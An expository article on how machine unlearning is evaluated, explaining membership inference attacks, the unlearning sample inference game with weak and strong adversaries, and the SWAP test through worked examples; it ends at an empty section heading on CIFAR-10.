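# Weak and strong adversaries in evaluating machine unlearning

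## Background on unlearning and membership inference

Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen training data from a trained model. After a developer unlearns a photograph, for example, the model should behave as if it had never been trained on that photograph. Researchers usually test an unlearning method by giving an attacking program access to the unlearned model and one data point. The program must guess whether the point was unlearned or never used in training. Tu, Hu and Ma (2024), in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, call this attacker weak because it receives only one point before guessing. A strong attacker can request many points, all from one of these two groups, and use them together to guess which group they came from.

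### Deletion requests and trained models

The demand for unlearning comes largely from data protection law. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people require an organisation to erase their personal data, and California has a comparable law. The European right applies only on six grounds, such as when a person withdraws consent or the organisation processed the data unlawfully. The organisation can also refuse under five exceptions, one of which protects freedom of expression. Erasure is still among the data rights that people exercise most often, according to the *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026), a report by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the authorities that enforce the GDPR.

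Erasing data from a customer database means deleting rows, but a trained model has no such rows. Training adjusts many numerical parameters, and each training point may slightly change many of them. In an opinion on AI models, the EDPB (2024) warned that personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters, and that someone may later be able to extract the data even if the developer never meant the model to reveal it. In its guidelines on web scraping, the EDPB (2026) added that, with current techniques, developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model.

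*Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) surveys the dispute over how far the right to erasure then reaches. It quotes Juliussen and colleagues, who hold that Article 17 entitles a person to full retraining, since no other method has a proven guarantee. The French data protection authority, the CNIL, holds that an organisation may in principle reject the request because retraining costs so much. A cheap method that gave the same result as retraining would remove most of this conflict, but someone would still have to show that the results matched, and Grasshoff and colleagues found no standard way to do this.

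### Retraining as the standard

Evaluators of unlearning use three sets of data. The forget set contains the training points that the developer must unlearn, and the retain set contains the rest of the training data. The test set contains comparable points not used in training. Suppose a company trains an image classifier on 10,000 photographs and then receives deletion requests for 1,000 of them. Those 1,000 are the forget set, and the other 9,000 are the retain set. For a test set, the evaluator takes 1,000 more photographs from the same source. Tu and colleagues require the forget and test sets to be the same size, to avoid biasing the comparison.

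Retraining, which means training from scratch on the retain set alone, is the standard for unlearning because a model cannot be influenced by data it was not trained on. However, retraining a large model is too expensive to repeat each time a user asks for deletion. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of more than $100 million for training GPT-4.

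Exact unlearning produces models from the same distribution as retraining, but with less computation. The best-known scheme, by Bourtoule and colleagues, splits the training data into separate shards, trains one model on each shard and combines the models' predictions. If the company above had used ten shards of 1,000 photographs, it could delete one photograph by retraining one small model on the remaining 999 photographs in that shard and leaving the other nine models unchanged. The scheme saves less computation when deletion requests are spread over more shards. Each shard also needs enough data to train a reasonably accurate model, which makes the scheme hard to apply to the largest systems.

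Approximate unlearning edits a model that has already been trained. A developer might take training steps that raise the model's error on the forget set, or continue training on the retain set in the hope that the model loses what it learned from the forget set. These heuristics have no formal guarantee. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, distinguish them from certified methods, which come with a proof that the edited model is close to a retrained one. Most such proofs assume a convex loss, roughly an error surface with a single valley, which deep neural networks do not have. Only a handful of recent methods avoid that assumption. For most approximate methods on deep networks, the evidence of forgetting is therefore experimental.

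### Why one model's errors are not enough

A model retrained without the deleted photographs would still label most of them correctly, so high error on the forget set does not show that unlearning has succeeded. The retrained model has learned from other photographs what a cat looks like, and the cats in the forget set look much like the rest. Suppose it labels 90% of both the forget set and the test set correctly. An unlearned model that scores 90% on the test set but 20% on the forget set is then far less accurate on the deleted photographs than it should be. An attacker can use these unusual failures to identify the deleted photographs as easily as unusual successes.

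Matching the retrained model's error would not be enough to show that unlearning worked either, because retraining on the same retain set produces a different model each time. Training starts from random parameters and takes the data in random order. Suppose an evaluator retrains 100 times without one photograph and records each model's confidence on it, meaning the probability the model assigns to the correct label. The values range from 0.50 to 0.90 and average 0.70. The evaluator then trains on all the data and unlearns the photograph, also 100 times, and every value lies between 0.68 and 0.72, with the same average. Any one of these unlearned models would look unremarkable among the retrained ones. But the two procedures are easy to tell apart, because a confidence of 0.55 can only have come from retraining, while a confidence of 0.70 more likely came from unlearning.

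The evaluator therefore has to compare two distributions of models, one over the models that unlearning could have produced and one over those that retraining could have produced. Hayes and colleagues describe indistinguishability between these distributions as a common definition of the goal. They also explain why measuring the distance between two models' parameters is a poor substitute for this comparison. Two networks can compute the same function with their internal units in a different order, which puts their parameters far apart, and two correct retraining runs may end with quite different parameters. Estimating the distributions directly takes a great many training runs, so evaluators mostly rely on the models' outputs.

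According to *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026), the outputs of an ideal unlearned model should give no sign that the forget set was ever in the training data, and should be distributed like a retrained model's. A model that returns the same answer to every input meets the first condition but not the second, because its outputs reveal nothing about its training data but are distributed differently from a retrained model's.

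### Membership inference

A membership inference attack guesses from a model's behaviour whether a given data point was in its training data. It works because models tend to overfit, so they respond differently to examples they trained on than to new ones, typically with more confident predictions. The attacker ordinarily tries to separate training data from unseen data, but in the version for unlearning tries to separate the forget set from the test set. If unlearning has worked, both sets are equally new to the model and the attacker can do no better than chance.

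For example, an attacker might see an unlearned model's confidence on ten photographs, five from the forget set and five from the test set, without the set labels. The confidences are 0.98, 0.95, 0.91, 0.84 and 0.62 on the forget-set photographs, and 0.96, 0.88, 0.79, 0.70 and 0.41 on the test-set photographs. The attacker uses a threshold of 0.90, answering "forget set" at or above it and "test set" below it. Three of the five forget-set photographs meet the threshold, so the true-positive rate, the share of forget-set points that the attacker correctly calls "forget set", is 0.6. One of the five test-set photographs also meets it, so the false-positive rate, the share of test-set points that the attacker wrongly calls "forget set", is 0.2.

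The attacker's advantage is the difference between the two rates, here 0.4. Counting the "test set" answers gives the same figure: the attacker says "test set" for four of the five test-set photographs and for two of the five from the forget set, and 0.8 − 0.4 is again 0.4. An advantage of 0 is what guessing achieves, and 1 is certainty. Other thresholds trade the two kinds of answer against each other:

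| Threshold | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.80 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.60 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Neither rate is very informative without the other. At a threshold of 0.60, the attacker identifies every forget-set photograph, but mostly because it labels nearly every photograph as forget-set.

Many papers report accuracy instead of advantage. With equal numbers of forget-set and test-set points, advantage is twice the accuracy minus one, so the 70% accuracy at the 0.90 threshold corresponds to the advantage of 0.4. Hayes and colleagues attacked image classifiers that had undergone no unlearning and were right a little over 78% of the time, an advantage of about 0.56. Some of the errors may have occurred because models do not memorise every training point, as Grasshoff and colleagues note, and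 an attacker cannot detect a point that left no trace.

Ten photographs are too few for a real test, since a single one changes a rate by 0.2. If the five in the forget set happen to be easy, a retrained model will also be confident about them, and the attacker will score above zero even though there is nothing left to forget. The table also overstates the attacker's success, because the best threshold is chosen knowing which set each photograph belongs to. A real attacker must choose the threshold beforehand, using other data.

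Shadow models are models that an attacker trains to learn how outputs differ when a point is in or out of the training data. Shokri and colleagues introduced this method. The attacker collects data resembling the target model's training data, trains several models on parts of it with the target's training algorithm, and records their outputs. Because the attacker chose each training set, the attacker can label every output "in" or "out". The attacker uses these labelled outputs to train a classifier or choose a threshold, then applies it to the target model. When the target is an unlearned model, the attacker should also put the shadow models through the unlearning procedure, because a point that a model learned and then unlearned may affect its outputs differently from one that it only learned. More elaborate attacks, such as likelihood-ratio attacks, use shadow models to fit a separate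 rule for each point.

An evaluator who runs such an attack hopes that it will fail. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) separates attacks for evaluation from attacks that model a real intruder, and notes that evaluators typically grant the attacker extensive knowledge, often including the model's internals. This is sensible because withstanding a well-informed attacker gives more reassurance than withstanding an ignorant one, even though a real intruder may never have such access.

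### Indistinguishability as a guarantee

Certified methods replace the attacker with a mathematical condition from differential privacy, a theory that limits how much the output of a computation can reveal about the data behind it. Let U be the random model that unlearning produces and R the random model that retraining produces. Sarmasarkar and colleagues give the general definition. Applied to these two models, it makes U and R (ε, δ)-indistinguishable if, for every set S of possible models,

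$$\Pr[U \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[R \in S] + \delta,$$

and the same inequality holds with U and R exchanged. In words, no outcome may be much more probable under one procedure than under the other. The number ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ allows a small additional gap. When both are zero the distributions are identical and unlearning is exact.

The set S can be any collection of models, including all those on which an attacker, given a particular photograph, would answer "forget set". The inequality gives little protection unless ε is small. Suppose that δ = 0 and the attacker gives this answer for 20% of retrained models. With ε = 0.1, the attacker can give the same answer for at most 22.1% of unlearned models, since e^0.1 is about 1.105. The limit rises to about 54% at ε = 1, and at ε = 2 the inequality sets no limit, because 20% multiplied by e^2, or about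 7.4, is more than 100%.

Because the condition holds for every S, it covers every test anyone could run on the unlearned model, whereas an experiment covers only the test the evaluator thought of. An attack that succeeds against unlearned models and fails against retrained ones has exposed a difference between them. Hayes and colleagues argue that when an attack is far from the best possible one, its failure is weak evidence about the unlearning method. The EDPB similarly cautions regulators that passing tests against known attacks is evidence of resistance to those attacks only. The attacks in common use also judge each data point separately, so they could miss a trace that is too faint to detect in one photograph but clear in the average of a thousand. Their failure therefore may not show that the model has forgotten the data.

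## The guessing game and its two adversaries

*A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (Tu et al., NeurIPS 2025) defines the unlearning sample inference game. Both kinds of attacker can play it, those that judge one data point at a time and those that judge many together. In a cryptographic game, a challenger runs a protocol that hides a secret, and an adversary interacts with the protocol and tries to guess it. Here the challenger is the unlearning method under evaluation, and the secret is whether the adversary's data points come from the forget set or the test set.

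### The split, the oracle and the model

A game is a tuple $\mathcal{G} = (\mathrm{UL}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{D}, \mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{D}}, \alpha)$, where UL is the unlearning method, $\mathcal{A}$ is the adversary and $\mathcal{D}$ is a finite dataset. The sensitivity distribution $\mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{D}}$ gives each data point a weight, and the unlearning portion $\alpha$ is the share of the training data that the challenger must unlearn.

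A play begins with a random split of the dataset into a retain set R, a forget set F and a test set T. The sets do not overlap, and their sizes must satisfy

$$\alpha = \frac{|F|}{|R \cup F|} \qquad \text{and} \qquad |F| = |T|.$$

Together the two conditions determine the sizes of all three sets, and the forget set has α|𝒟|/(1 + α) points. If α is 0.1, the value Tu and colleagues normally use in their experiments, 11,000 photographs divide into 1,000 to forget, 1,000 for testing and 9,000 to retain. The company with 1,000 deletion requests had sets of the same sizes.

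The company's customers chose which photographs to delete, but in the game the data are split at random, with every split of the right sizes equally likely. Tu and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that it is hard to estimate which data people will ask to delete, and that most evaluations of unlearning also pick the forget set at random. They acknowledge that other forget sets, such as an entire class of images, can be much harder to unlearn, and that their proofs do not extend easily to splits that favour some points over others. Real requests may well cluster, because one person or website often owns many of the points. A good score in this game is therefore better evidence about scattered deletions than about clustered ones.

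Next comes a secret bit b, which controls the sample oracle, the part of the game that gives the adversary data points. When b = 0, every point comes from the forget set, and when b = 1, every point comes from the test set. The bit stays the same for the whole play, so the adversary never receives a mixture. Writing s for the split (R, F, T), the oracle is

$$\mathcal{O}_s(0) = \mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{D}}|_F, \qquad \mathcal{O}_s(1) = \mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{D}}|_T,$$

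which means that it samples from the chosen set in proportion to the sensitivity weights. Suppose a forget set holds only four photographs, a medical scan with weight 7 and three holiday pictures with weight 1 each. The oracle will return the scan in 70% of draws. An unlearning method that leaves a trace of the scan will then score much worse than it would under equal weights. An evaluator can also give some points a weight of zero, which has the same effect as making the forget and test sets unequal in size. Tu and colleagues had no reason to prefer any image in their experiments, so they used equal weights.

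The challenger receives R and F, trains a model on both and then unlearns F. If LR is the learning algorithm, the adversary faces the model

$$m = \mathrm{UL}(\mathrm{LR}(R \cup F),\, F).$$

The challenger unlearns F whatever the secret bit is, so the bit affects only the points the adversary receives, not the model. Training and unlearning both involve chance, so m is a random draw from a distribution of possible models. The challenger may also choose the learning algorithm, because certified methods often need a training procedure designed for the unlearning step.

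Finally, the adversary interacts with the model and the oracle without knowing the split or the bit, and answers 0 for "forget set" or 1 for "test set". By default, the adversary has black-box access, so it can send the model inputs and see its outputs, but the game also works if the adversary can read the model's parameters. The adversary must be efficient, which for a black-box adversary means that its running time is at most polynomial in the size of the dataset. This also limits how many draws and queries it can make.

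### Advantage and Unlearning Quality

To score an adversary, Tu and colleagues compare how often it answers "test set" under each value of the bit:

$$\mathrm{Adv}(\mathcal{A}, \mathrm{UL}) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}_\alpha|}\left|\,\sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}_\alpha} \Pr\!\left[\mathcal{A}^{\mathcal{O}_s(0)}(m) = 1\right] - \sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}_\alpha} \Pr\!\left[\mathcal{A}^{\mathcal{O}_s(1)}(m) = 1\right]\right|.$$

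Here $\mathcal{S}_\alpha$ is the set of allowed splits, and the superscript on $\mathcal{A}$ shows which oracle the adversary is calling. The probabilities are over the randomness in training, unlearning, the draws and the adversary's choices. As with the ten photographs, the advantage is the difference between two rates, but here each rate is an average over all splits. Because of the absolute value, an adversary that is reliably wrong gets the same score as it would if its answers were reversed, which would make it reliably right.

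The absolute value bars enclose the whole difference, so gaps on different splits can cancel. An adversary whose gap is 0.4 on half of the splits and −0.4 on the other half has an advantage of zero. This can happen when an adversary calls certain photographs "test set" because of what they depict, whether or not the model trained on them. This cancellation is also why every adversary has zero advantage against retraining.

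Adding up all the splits is infeasible in practice. A dataset of twelve points with α = 0.2 already has 2,970 splits, and each would need its own training runs. Tu and colleagues instead approximate the sum with the SWAP test, which needs only two splits, with the forget and test sets swapped between them.

Unlearning Quality turns the advantage into a score for the unlearning method:

$$\mathcal{Q}(\mathrm{UL}) = 1 - \sup_{\mathcal{A}} \mathrm{Adv}(\mathcal{A}, \mathrm{UL}).$$

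The symbol "sup" stands for the supremum, roughly the largest advantage any efficient adversary can reach. If that advantage were 0.40, the method's Unlearning Quality would be 0.60. A score of 1 means no efficient adversary can do better than chance.

An evaluator cannot try every adversary either. Tu and colleagues take the strongest of several existing attacks and assume that it comes close to the supremum. If a better attack exists, the true Unlearning Quality is lower than the one they report. One of their results suggests that the gap can be large. An image classifier that had undergone no unlearning, so that its forget set was still ordinary training data, received an Unlearning Quality of 0.587 because the best attack reached an advantage of only about 0.41. They attribute the high score partly to the attacks not being good enough.

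### One draw or many

The adversary in these definitions is the strong adversary. It may call the sample oracle repeatedly, and because the bit stays fixed, every draw is evidence about the same secret. The weak adversary works in two steps. It first learns a classifier f by interacting with the model, then makes exactly one draw x and answers f(x). Its advantage is

$$\mathrm{Adv}(\mathcal{A}_w, \mathrm{UL}) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}_\alpha|}\left|\,\sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}_\alpha} \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{O}_s(0)}\!\left[\mathcal{A}_w(m, x) = 1\right] - \sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}_\alpha} \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{O}_s(1)}\!\left[\mathcal{A}_w(m, x) = 1\right]\right|.$$

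This differs from the general formula only in that the adversary gets a single point x instead of free access to the oracle. As before, Tu and colleagues define Unlearning Quality for weak adversaries as one minus the largest weak advantage.

A strong adversary can ignore every draw after the first and play exactly as a weak one would. The best strong adversary therefore does at least as well as the best weak one, which gives

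$$\mathcal{Q}_{\text{strong}} \le \mathcal{Q}_{\text{weak}}.$$

A method with an Unlearning Quality of 0.95 against weak adversaries may score the same or far lower against strong ones. The paper uses the same name and symbol for both scores, so readers have to check which adversaries a reported score was measured against. All the scores in its experiments come from weak attacks.

The restriction to one draw is easy to misread as a restriction to one look at the model. Tu and colleagues write that the weak adversary queries the oracle exactly once, but they also describe black-box access as "oracle access" to the model. What the weak adversary may call only once is the sample oracle, which supplies data points. It may query the model as often as efficiency allows, both before and after the draw. The attackers below all face the same unlearned model:

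| What the attacker does | Draws | Queries | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the model's confidence on one drawn photograph | 1 | 1 | Weak |
| Checks its confidence on one drawn photograph and 500 cropped copies | 1 | 501 | Weak |
| Sets a threshold using 20,000 of the attacker's own photographs, then applies it to one drawn photograph | 1 | 20,001 | Weak |
| Averages the model's confidence over 1,000 drawn photographs and makes one guess | 1,000 | 1,000 | Strong |

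Testing a weak attack on many points does not make it strong. If an evaluator runs one on 1,000 forget-set photographs and 1,000 test-set photographs, each of the 2,000 guesses is a separate play with one draw, and the attacker cannot use one photograph as evidence about another. The evaluator, who knows the right answers, averages the results only to estimate how often the attack succeeds.

An attacker can study many points from the forget set and still judge each point alone. *Adversarial Machine Unlearning* (Di, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes a different game, in which an unlearner edits a model while anticipating an auditor's best attack. The auditor trains a classifier on the model's outputs for correctly labeled forget-set and test-set points. The auditor therefore has more information than the adversary in the unlearning sample inference game, who does not know the split. But theVclassifier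 labels each point from the model's output for that point, without combining evidence from several points.

### Why the game has both

The weak adversary matches the attacks that were available. According to Tu and colleagues, the leading membership inference attacks decide on each data point independently and ignore covariance, or how the model's outputs on different points vary together. Such an attack has no rule for combining a second draw with the first. In their experiments, the researchers set aside half of their data to train shadow models and ran four attacks. One was the shadow-model attack of Shokri and colleagues. The other three, from Song and Mittal, use simpler signals: whether the model labels the point correctly, how confident it is in the correct label, and a version of entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its predictions over the possible labels.

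Tu and colleagues note that every available attack they knew of was weak, so they had built their theory around an adversary they could not test. Attacks that use some points as evidence about others have appeared since, including one in *Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks* (2025).

Tu and colleagues defined the strong adversary anyway, partly because whatever holds for every strong adversary also holds for every weak one. They also argue that the strong adversary is closer to what a large-scale attacker would want. Their example is a web page with several images. They assume that a program collecting training data from the web will take either all the images on a page or none. If a page has 40 photographs, the attacker can then use all 40 to answer one question about the page. An attacker who is only slightly better than chance on each photograph may be much better than chance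 on the page.

The example is about whether a company trained on the images at all, but it also applies to unlearning when one request covers many data points. For instance, a photographer might ask the company to unlearn an entire portfolio and later want to check that it did. The photographer would have little reason to judge each picture separately.

The assumption about web pages will not always hold, because a filter that discards small or duplicate images can leave only some of a page's images in the training data. The example also fits the formal game only loosely. A random split would scatter the 40 photographs over the retain, forget and test sets, and the oracle would then return points from across one set instead of from one page. An evaluator could keep each page together by treating it as a single data point. One draw would then supply all 40 photographs and a weak adversary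 could combine them, so whether an attacker counts as weak depends partly on what the evaluator treats as a data point.

### One-point games

Hayes and colleagues define a game in which the adversary receives only one point. The challenger samples a training set from a data distribution, trains a model on it and unlearns some of the training points. The challenger then flips a fair coin to set a bit b. The adversary receives the unlearned model and a point z, which is an unlearned point if b = 1 and a point from outside the training set if b = 0. The bit has the opposite meaning in the unlearning sample inference game. The adversary, which has access to the data distribution, the training algorithm and the unlearning method, builds a decision rule h and wins if h(z) = b.

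This adversary is weak in Tu and colleagues' terms, because their formula for weak advantage requires only that the answer depend on the model and one point. Their weak adversary learns its classifier f before the draw, while the adversary of Hayes and colleagues can design a rule for the point it has received. But f can itself be a procedure that fits a new rule to each point, as long as the whole computation is efficient.

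The two games differ more in how they turn guesses into a score. Hayes and colleagues report the attack's accuracy. Tu and colleagues object that if accuracy is still the measure, the game adds little beyond a clear experimental procedure. Their objection to the score is reasonable, because accuracy on a single split lacks the cancellation built into Tu and colleagues' definition of advantage. But Hayes and colleagues went further with the attacks, fitting a rule to each photograph, which none of the four attacks in the other paper does.

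Both games leave out the data that the developer kept. Hayes and colleagues note that a data point can have three histories after unlearning: the model never trained on it, trained on it and unlearned it, or trained on it and retained it. Like other researchers, they mostly study the first two. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* adapts their game to three classes, which makes the adversary's task harder, but the adversary still guesses from a single point.

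### Other meanings of "strong"

Unlearning researchers also call an attacker strong for reasons unrelated to the number of draws. Hayes and colleagues use the word for point-specific attacks. For each photograph, their attack U-LiRA takes 128 models that unlearned it and 128 models trained without it. It fits a bell curve to each group's rescaled confidences, then checks which curve better fits the confidence of the model under attack. Against the two unlearning methods that had looked most secure, U-LiRA's margin over random guessing was two to three times that of a population attack, which applies the same rule to every photograph. But U-LiRA makes each guess from a single draw, so it is still a weak adversary in the unlearning sample inference game.

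Sarmasarkar and colleagues define a strong adversary as one that knows the training and unlearning algorithms, the model's initial weights and the order of the training data. It does not know other sources of randomness, such as noise added during training, and it works only from the unlearned model. Knowing the initial weights and data order lets the adversary predict a retrained model's behavior more precisely, and so detect smaller departures from it. Their auditor also guesses about many batches of data in one run, but each batch has its own hidden status, in or out of the forget set, whereas in the unlearning sample inference game one hidden bit covers every draw.

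An adversary's strength can also refer to its access to the system. *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of adversary: those with no access, those who see the model's outputs, and those who know its parameters, for example before and after unlearning. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* considers an attacker who can use both the original and the unlearned model. Comparing the two models may reveal a change that the unlearned model alone would not, even if the attacker has only one data point.

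*Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (2025) gives the adversary still more information, namely the original model, the training data and the forget set. The adversary then has to decide whether another model was produced by unlearning or by retraining. The researchers call their definition of successful unlearning strong. They could tell unlearned models from retrained ones for a range of representative methods, using membership inference scores and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The number of draws doesn't matter in this game, because the adversary already has the whole forget set and has to guess how the model was produced.

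Some papers instead let the adversary influence which data the developer unlearns. Some attackers in *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* can add their own points to the training data, and the paper describes attacks that rely on specially crafted deletion requests. Hayes and colleagues considered letting the adversary in their game pick both the training set and the forget set, which would measure the worst leakage possible for any data, but decided against it because they wanted to study datasets that produce useful models.

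In one comparison of unlearning methods, *Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses "adversarial" deletion to mean deleting a fixed forget set containing 10% of the data, with no attacker who reacts to anything. A ranking rule selects these points once, using the model before unlearning, to make the deletion as hard as possible. An evaluator could test the resulting model with either a weak or a strong adversary, since the difficulty of the forget set does not determine how many of its points the attacker may draw.

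## How the score gives a retrained model zero advantage

Retraining should get a perfect unlearning score, because a retrained model has never seen the forget set. Raw attack accuracy does not reliably give it one. Tu and colleagues show why with a toy example. An attack uses a model retrained on other data to estimate the probability that each of six data points, A to F, belongs to the forget set. It answers "forget set" if the estimate is at least 0.5.

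| Point | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Answer | forget | test | test | test | forget | forget |

The retrained model was trained on none of these six points, so the attack's estimates can only reflect what the points look like. A, for example, may be a photograph that almost any classifier would label confidently. The attack guesses that A, E and F are in the forget set. If the forget set is A, B and C, the attack is right about A and D and wrong about the other four, an accuracy of 33%. If the forget set is D, E and F, the same guesses are right about B, C, E and F, an accuracy of 67%. An evaluator who happened to use the second split might conclude that the retrained model was leaking data it was never trained on.

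Real experiments have the same problem. Many papers report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that an attack ranks a random forget-set point above a random test-set point. Tu and colleagues computed one minus the AUC, so that a higher score means better unlearning. A classifier with no unlearning scored 0.380. The score was 0.244 after selective synaptic dampening, which shrinks the parameters that matter much more to the forget set than to the rest of the training data. By this measure, doing nothing worked better than dampening, although dampening came closest to retraining when Tu and colleagues used their own score.

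### Pairing each split with its swap

Advantage avoids this problem because it averages over splits, with every point in the forget set in some and in the test set in others. The proof pairs each split s = (R, F, T) with its swap s′ = (R, T, F), which keeps the retain set but exchanges the forget and test sets. The swap is also an allowed split because F and T are the same size, and it is as likely as the original because the game draws splits uniformly. Swapping twice gives back the original split, so every allowed split belongs to exactly one pair.

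Retraining uses only R, so the retrained model comes from the same distribution under s and s′. Take any adversary and let p_F be the probability that it answers "test set" when it faces this model and the oracle draws from F. Let p_T be the same probability when the oracle draws from T. Under s, T is the test set, so the adversary's gap is p_T − p_F. Under s′, F is the test set, and the gap is p_F − p_T. The two gaps cancel:

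$$(p_T - p_F) + (p_F - p_T) = 0.$$

Every other pair cancels in the same way, so the sum over all splits is zero, and so is the advantage.

The argument holds however the adversary reaches its answer. The adversary may draw any number of times, read the parameters, and query the model and compute without limit. Retraining therefore has an Unlearning Quality of 1 against both weak and strong adversaries. An adversary may still do well on one split, as the attack on the six points did, but it then does equally badly on the swapped split.

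The two sets must be the same size because of strong adversaries. Suppose the forget set had 10 photographs and the test set 1,000, and the oracle drew from each with equal weights. In 20 draws, a strong adversary would see at least ten repeats from the forget set but usually none from the test set. It could win almost every time by counting repeats, even against a retrained model. A weak adversary gets only one draw, so it could not count repeats. With equal weights, each photograph outside the retain set would be equally likely to appear whatever the secret bit was, so its advantage against retraining would still be zero.

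A model that returns the same answer to every input also gets an Unlearning Quality of 1 against black-box adversaries. A score of 1 therefore does not imply that a method matches retraining, and evaluators have to measure accuracy on ordinary tasks separately.

### The SWAP test

The SWAP test of Tu and colleagues estimates the advantage from one of these pairs instead of all the splits. In the example with 11,000 photographs, the evaluator sets aside 9,000 as the retain set and divides the other 2,000 into two groups of 1,000, F and T. The evaluator trains a model on the retain set and F, unlearns F, and records the attack's gap between the two groups. The evaluator then trains another model on the retain set and T, unlearns T, and records the gap again. If g_s and g_s′ are the gaps, the estimated advantage is

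$$\overline{\mathrm{Adv}} = \frac{\left|\,g_s + g_{s'}\,\right|}{2}.$$

The evaluator must add the two gaps with their signs intact. For the retrained model in the six-point example, the gaps are −1/3 and 1/3, so the estimate is 0. Taking absolute values first would give 1/3.

For methods other than retraining, a single pair gives only an estimate of the advantage. In the full definition, gaps can cancel between pairs as well as within them, but in the SWAP test they can cancel only within the one pair. So for a fixed attack, the SWAP estimate is on average at least as large as the true advantage. The difference matters only if the attack succeeds on some pairs and is systematically wrong on others.

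The test evaluates an unlearning method, not a deployed model. A company cannot run it on its existing classifier alone, because half of the test needs a classifier trained on the photographs the company never used. Training the two models can also take as much computation as the retraining the company hoped to avoid. Tu and colleagues suggest running the test on a smaller dataset, because the ranking of methods stayed mostly the same when the researchers changed the amount of data.

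### Why two random splits fail

An evaluator could also choose two splits at random and average their gaps. Tu and colleagues prove that this would allow an adversary to reach an advantage of 1 against every unlearning method, including retraining. The adversary never looks at the model. It has a look-up table of the points that have the same role in both splits, and it follows three rules:

- If the point it draws is in both forget sets, it answers "forget set".
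- If the point is in both test sets, it answers "test set".
- If the point is in neither list, it draws again.

The adversary is always right when it stops, because an oracle drawing from a forget set can never return a point that is in both test sets, and one drawing from a test set can never return a point that is in both forget sets. The adversary is also efficient if the two splits overlap enough for it to find one of these shared points in reasonable time.

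At α = 0.1, each forget set contains 1/11 of the data. A photograph in the first forget set therefore has a 1/11 chance of also being in the second. If each set has 1,000 photographs, the expected overlap is about 91, and the adversary needs about 11 draws on average before it recognises one.

Now suppose that the same adversary has only one draw. It recognises the point with a probability of about 1/11 and otherwise has to guess. Its guesses are equally likely to be "test set" whichever set the point came from, so they add nothing to the gap. If g is the probability that it guesses "test set", its advantage is

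$$\left(\frac{1}{11} + \frac{10}{11}\,g\right) - \frac{10}{11}\,g = \frac{1}{11} \approx 0.09.$$

Two random splits are unsafe for testing weak adversaries. A longer table would also list the points that are in the forget or test set of one split and in the retain set of the other. The oracle never returns retained points, so an adversary that draws one of these points learns both which split is in use and which set the oracle is drawing from. Only points in the forget set of one split and the test set of the other remain ambiguous, and they make up about 1/11 of the draws. With this table, an adversary has an advantage of about 10/11, or 0.91, from a single draw.

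Neither table works in the SWAP test. A point from F is in the forget set in one split and the test set in the other, so an adversary that ignores the model is right in one split and wrong in the other. A real attacker would not have a list of the splits, but Tu and colleagues worry that an attack trained by machine learning could rely on similar information if researchers evaluated it on only a few splits.

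### Six points under imperfect unlearning

To test the score on imperfect unlearning, Tu and colleagues add two methods to the six-point example. The first leaves a faint trace of the forget set, which raises the attack's estimate for every point in that set by 0.1. The second leaves a clearer trace, which raises each of those estimates by 0.2. Estimates for the test set are the same as for the retrained model.

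In the SWAP test, each of the six points is in the forget set once and in the test set once. A point adds to the advantage only if the attack gives different answers in the two cases. Under the first method, only B's answer changes, because its estimate is 0.4 in the test set and 0.5 in the forget set. Under the second, C also reaches the threshold, rising from 0.3 to 0.5. Each of these points adds 1/6 to the advantage.

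| Method | Accuracy, forget set A, B, C | Accuracy, forget set D, E, F | Advantage | Unlearning Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 2/6 | 4/6 | 0 | 1 |
| Adds 0.1 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 1/6 | 5/6 |
| Adds 0.2 | 4/6 | 4/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Unlearning Quality ranks the three methods correctly and gives the same result however the evaluator divides the six points, whereas the attack's accuracy depends on the division. If the forget set is A, B and C, the accuracy is 33% against retraining and 50% against the first method, so the first method would wrongly look like perfect unlearning. Subtracting the attack's accuracy against retraining does not reliably correct for this. If the forget set is D, E and F, the accuracy is 4/6 against all three methods, so both imperfect methods would look as good as retraining.

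The score can still miss exposed points when unlearning pushes their estimates in opposite directions. For example, a third method might raise B's estimate from 0.4 to 0.5 when B is in the forget set, lower E's from 0.6 to 0.4 when E is in the forget set, and have no other effect. The attack's output then changes to "forget set" for B and "test set" for E. B adds 1/6 to the signed total and E subtracts 1/6, so the advantage is zero. The evaluator reports an Unlearning Quality of 1, even though the attack's output for two of the six points depends on whether they were in the forget set.

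This could happen with a real method that leaves traces of some photographs while making the model unusually bad at others. Trying more thresholds would catch part of the problem. At a threshold of 0.6, only E's answer changes, and the absolute value turns its −1/6 into an advantage of 1/6. No rule based on the estimate alone can do better, because an estimate of 0.4 means "test set" for B and "forget set" for E. An attack that fitted a separate rule to each point could detect both, giving an advantage of 1/3 and an Unlearning Quality of 2/3. The definition of Unlearning Quality takes the supremum over all attacks, so the perfect score comes from using one poorly chosen attack in place of the best one.

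### Unlearning Quality on CIFAR-10

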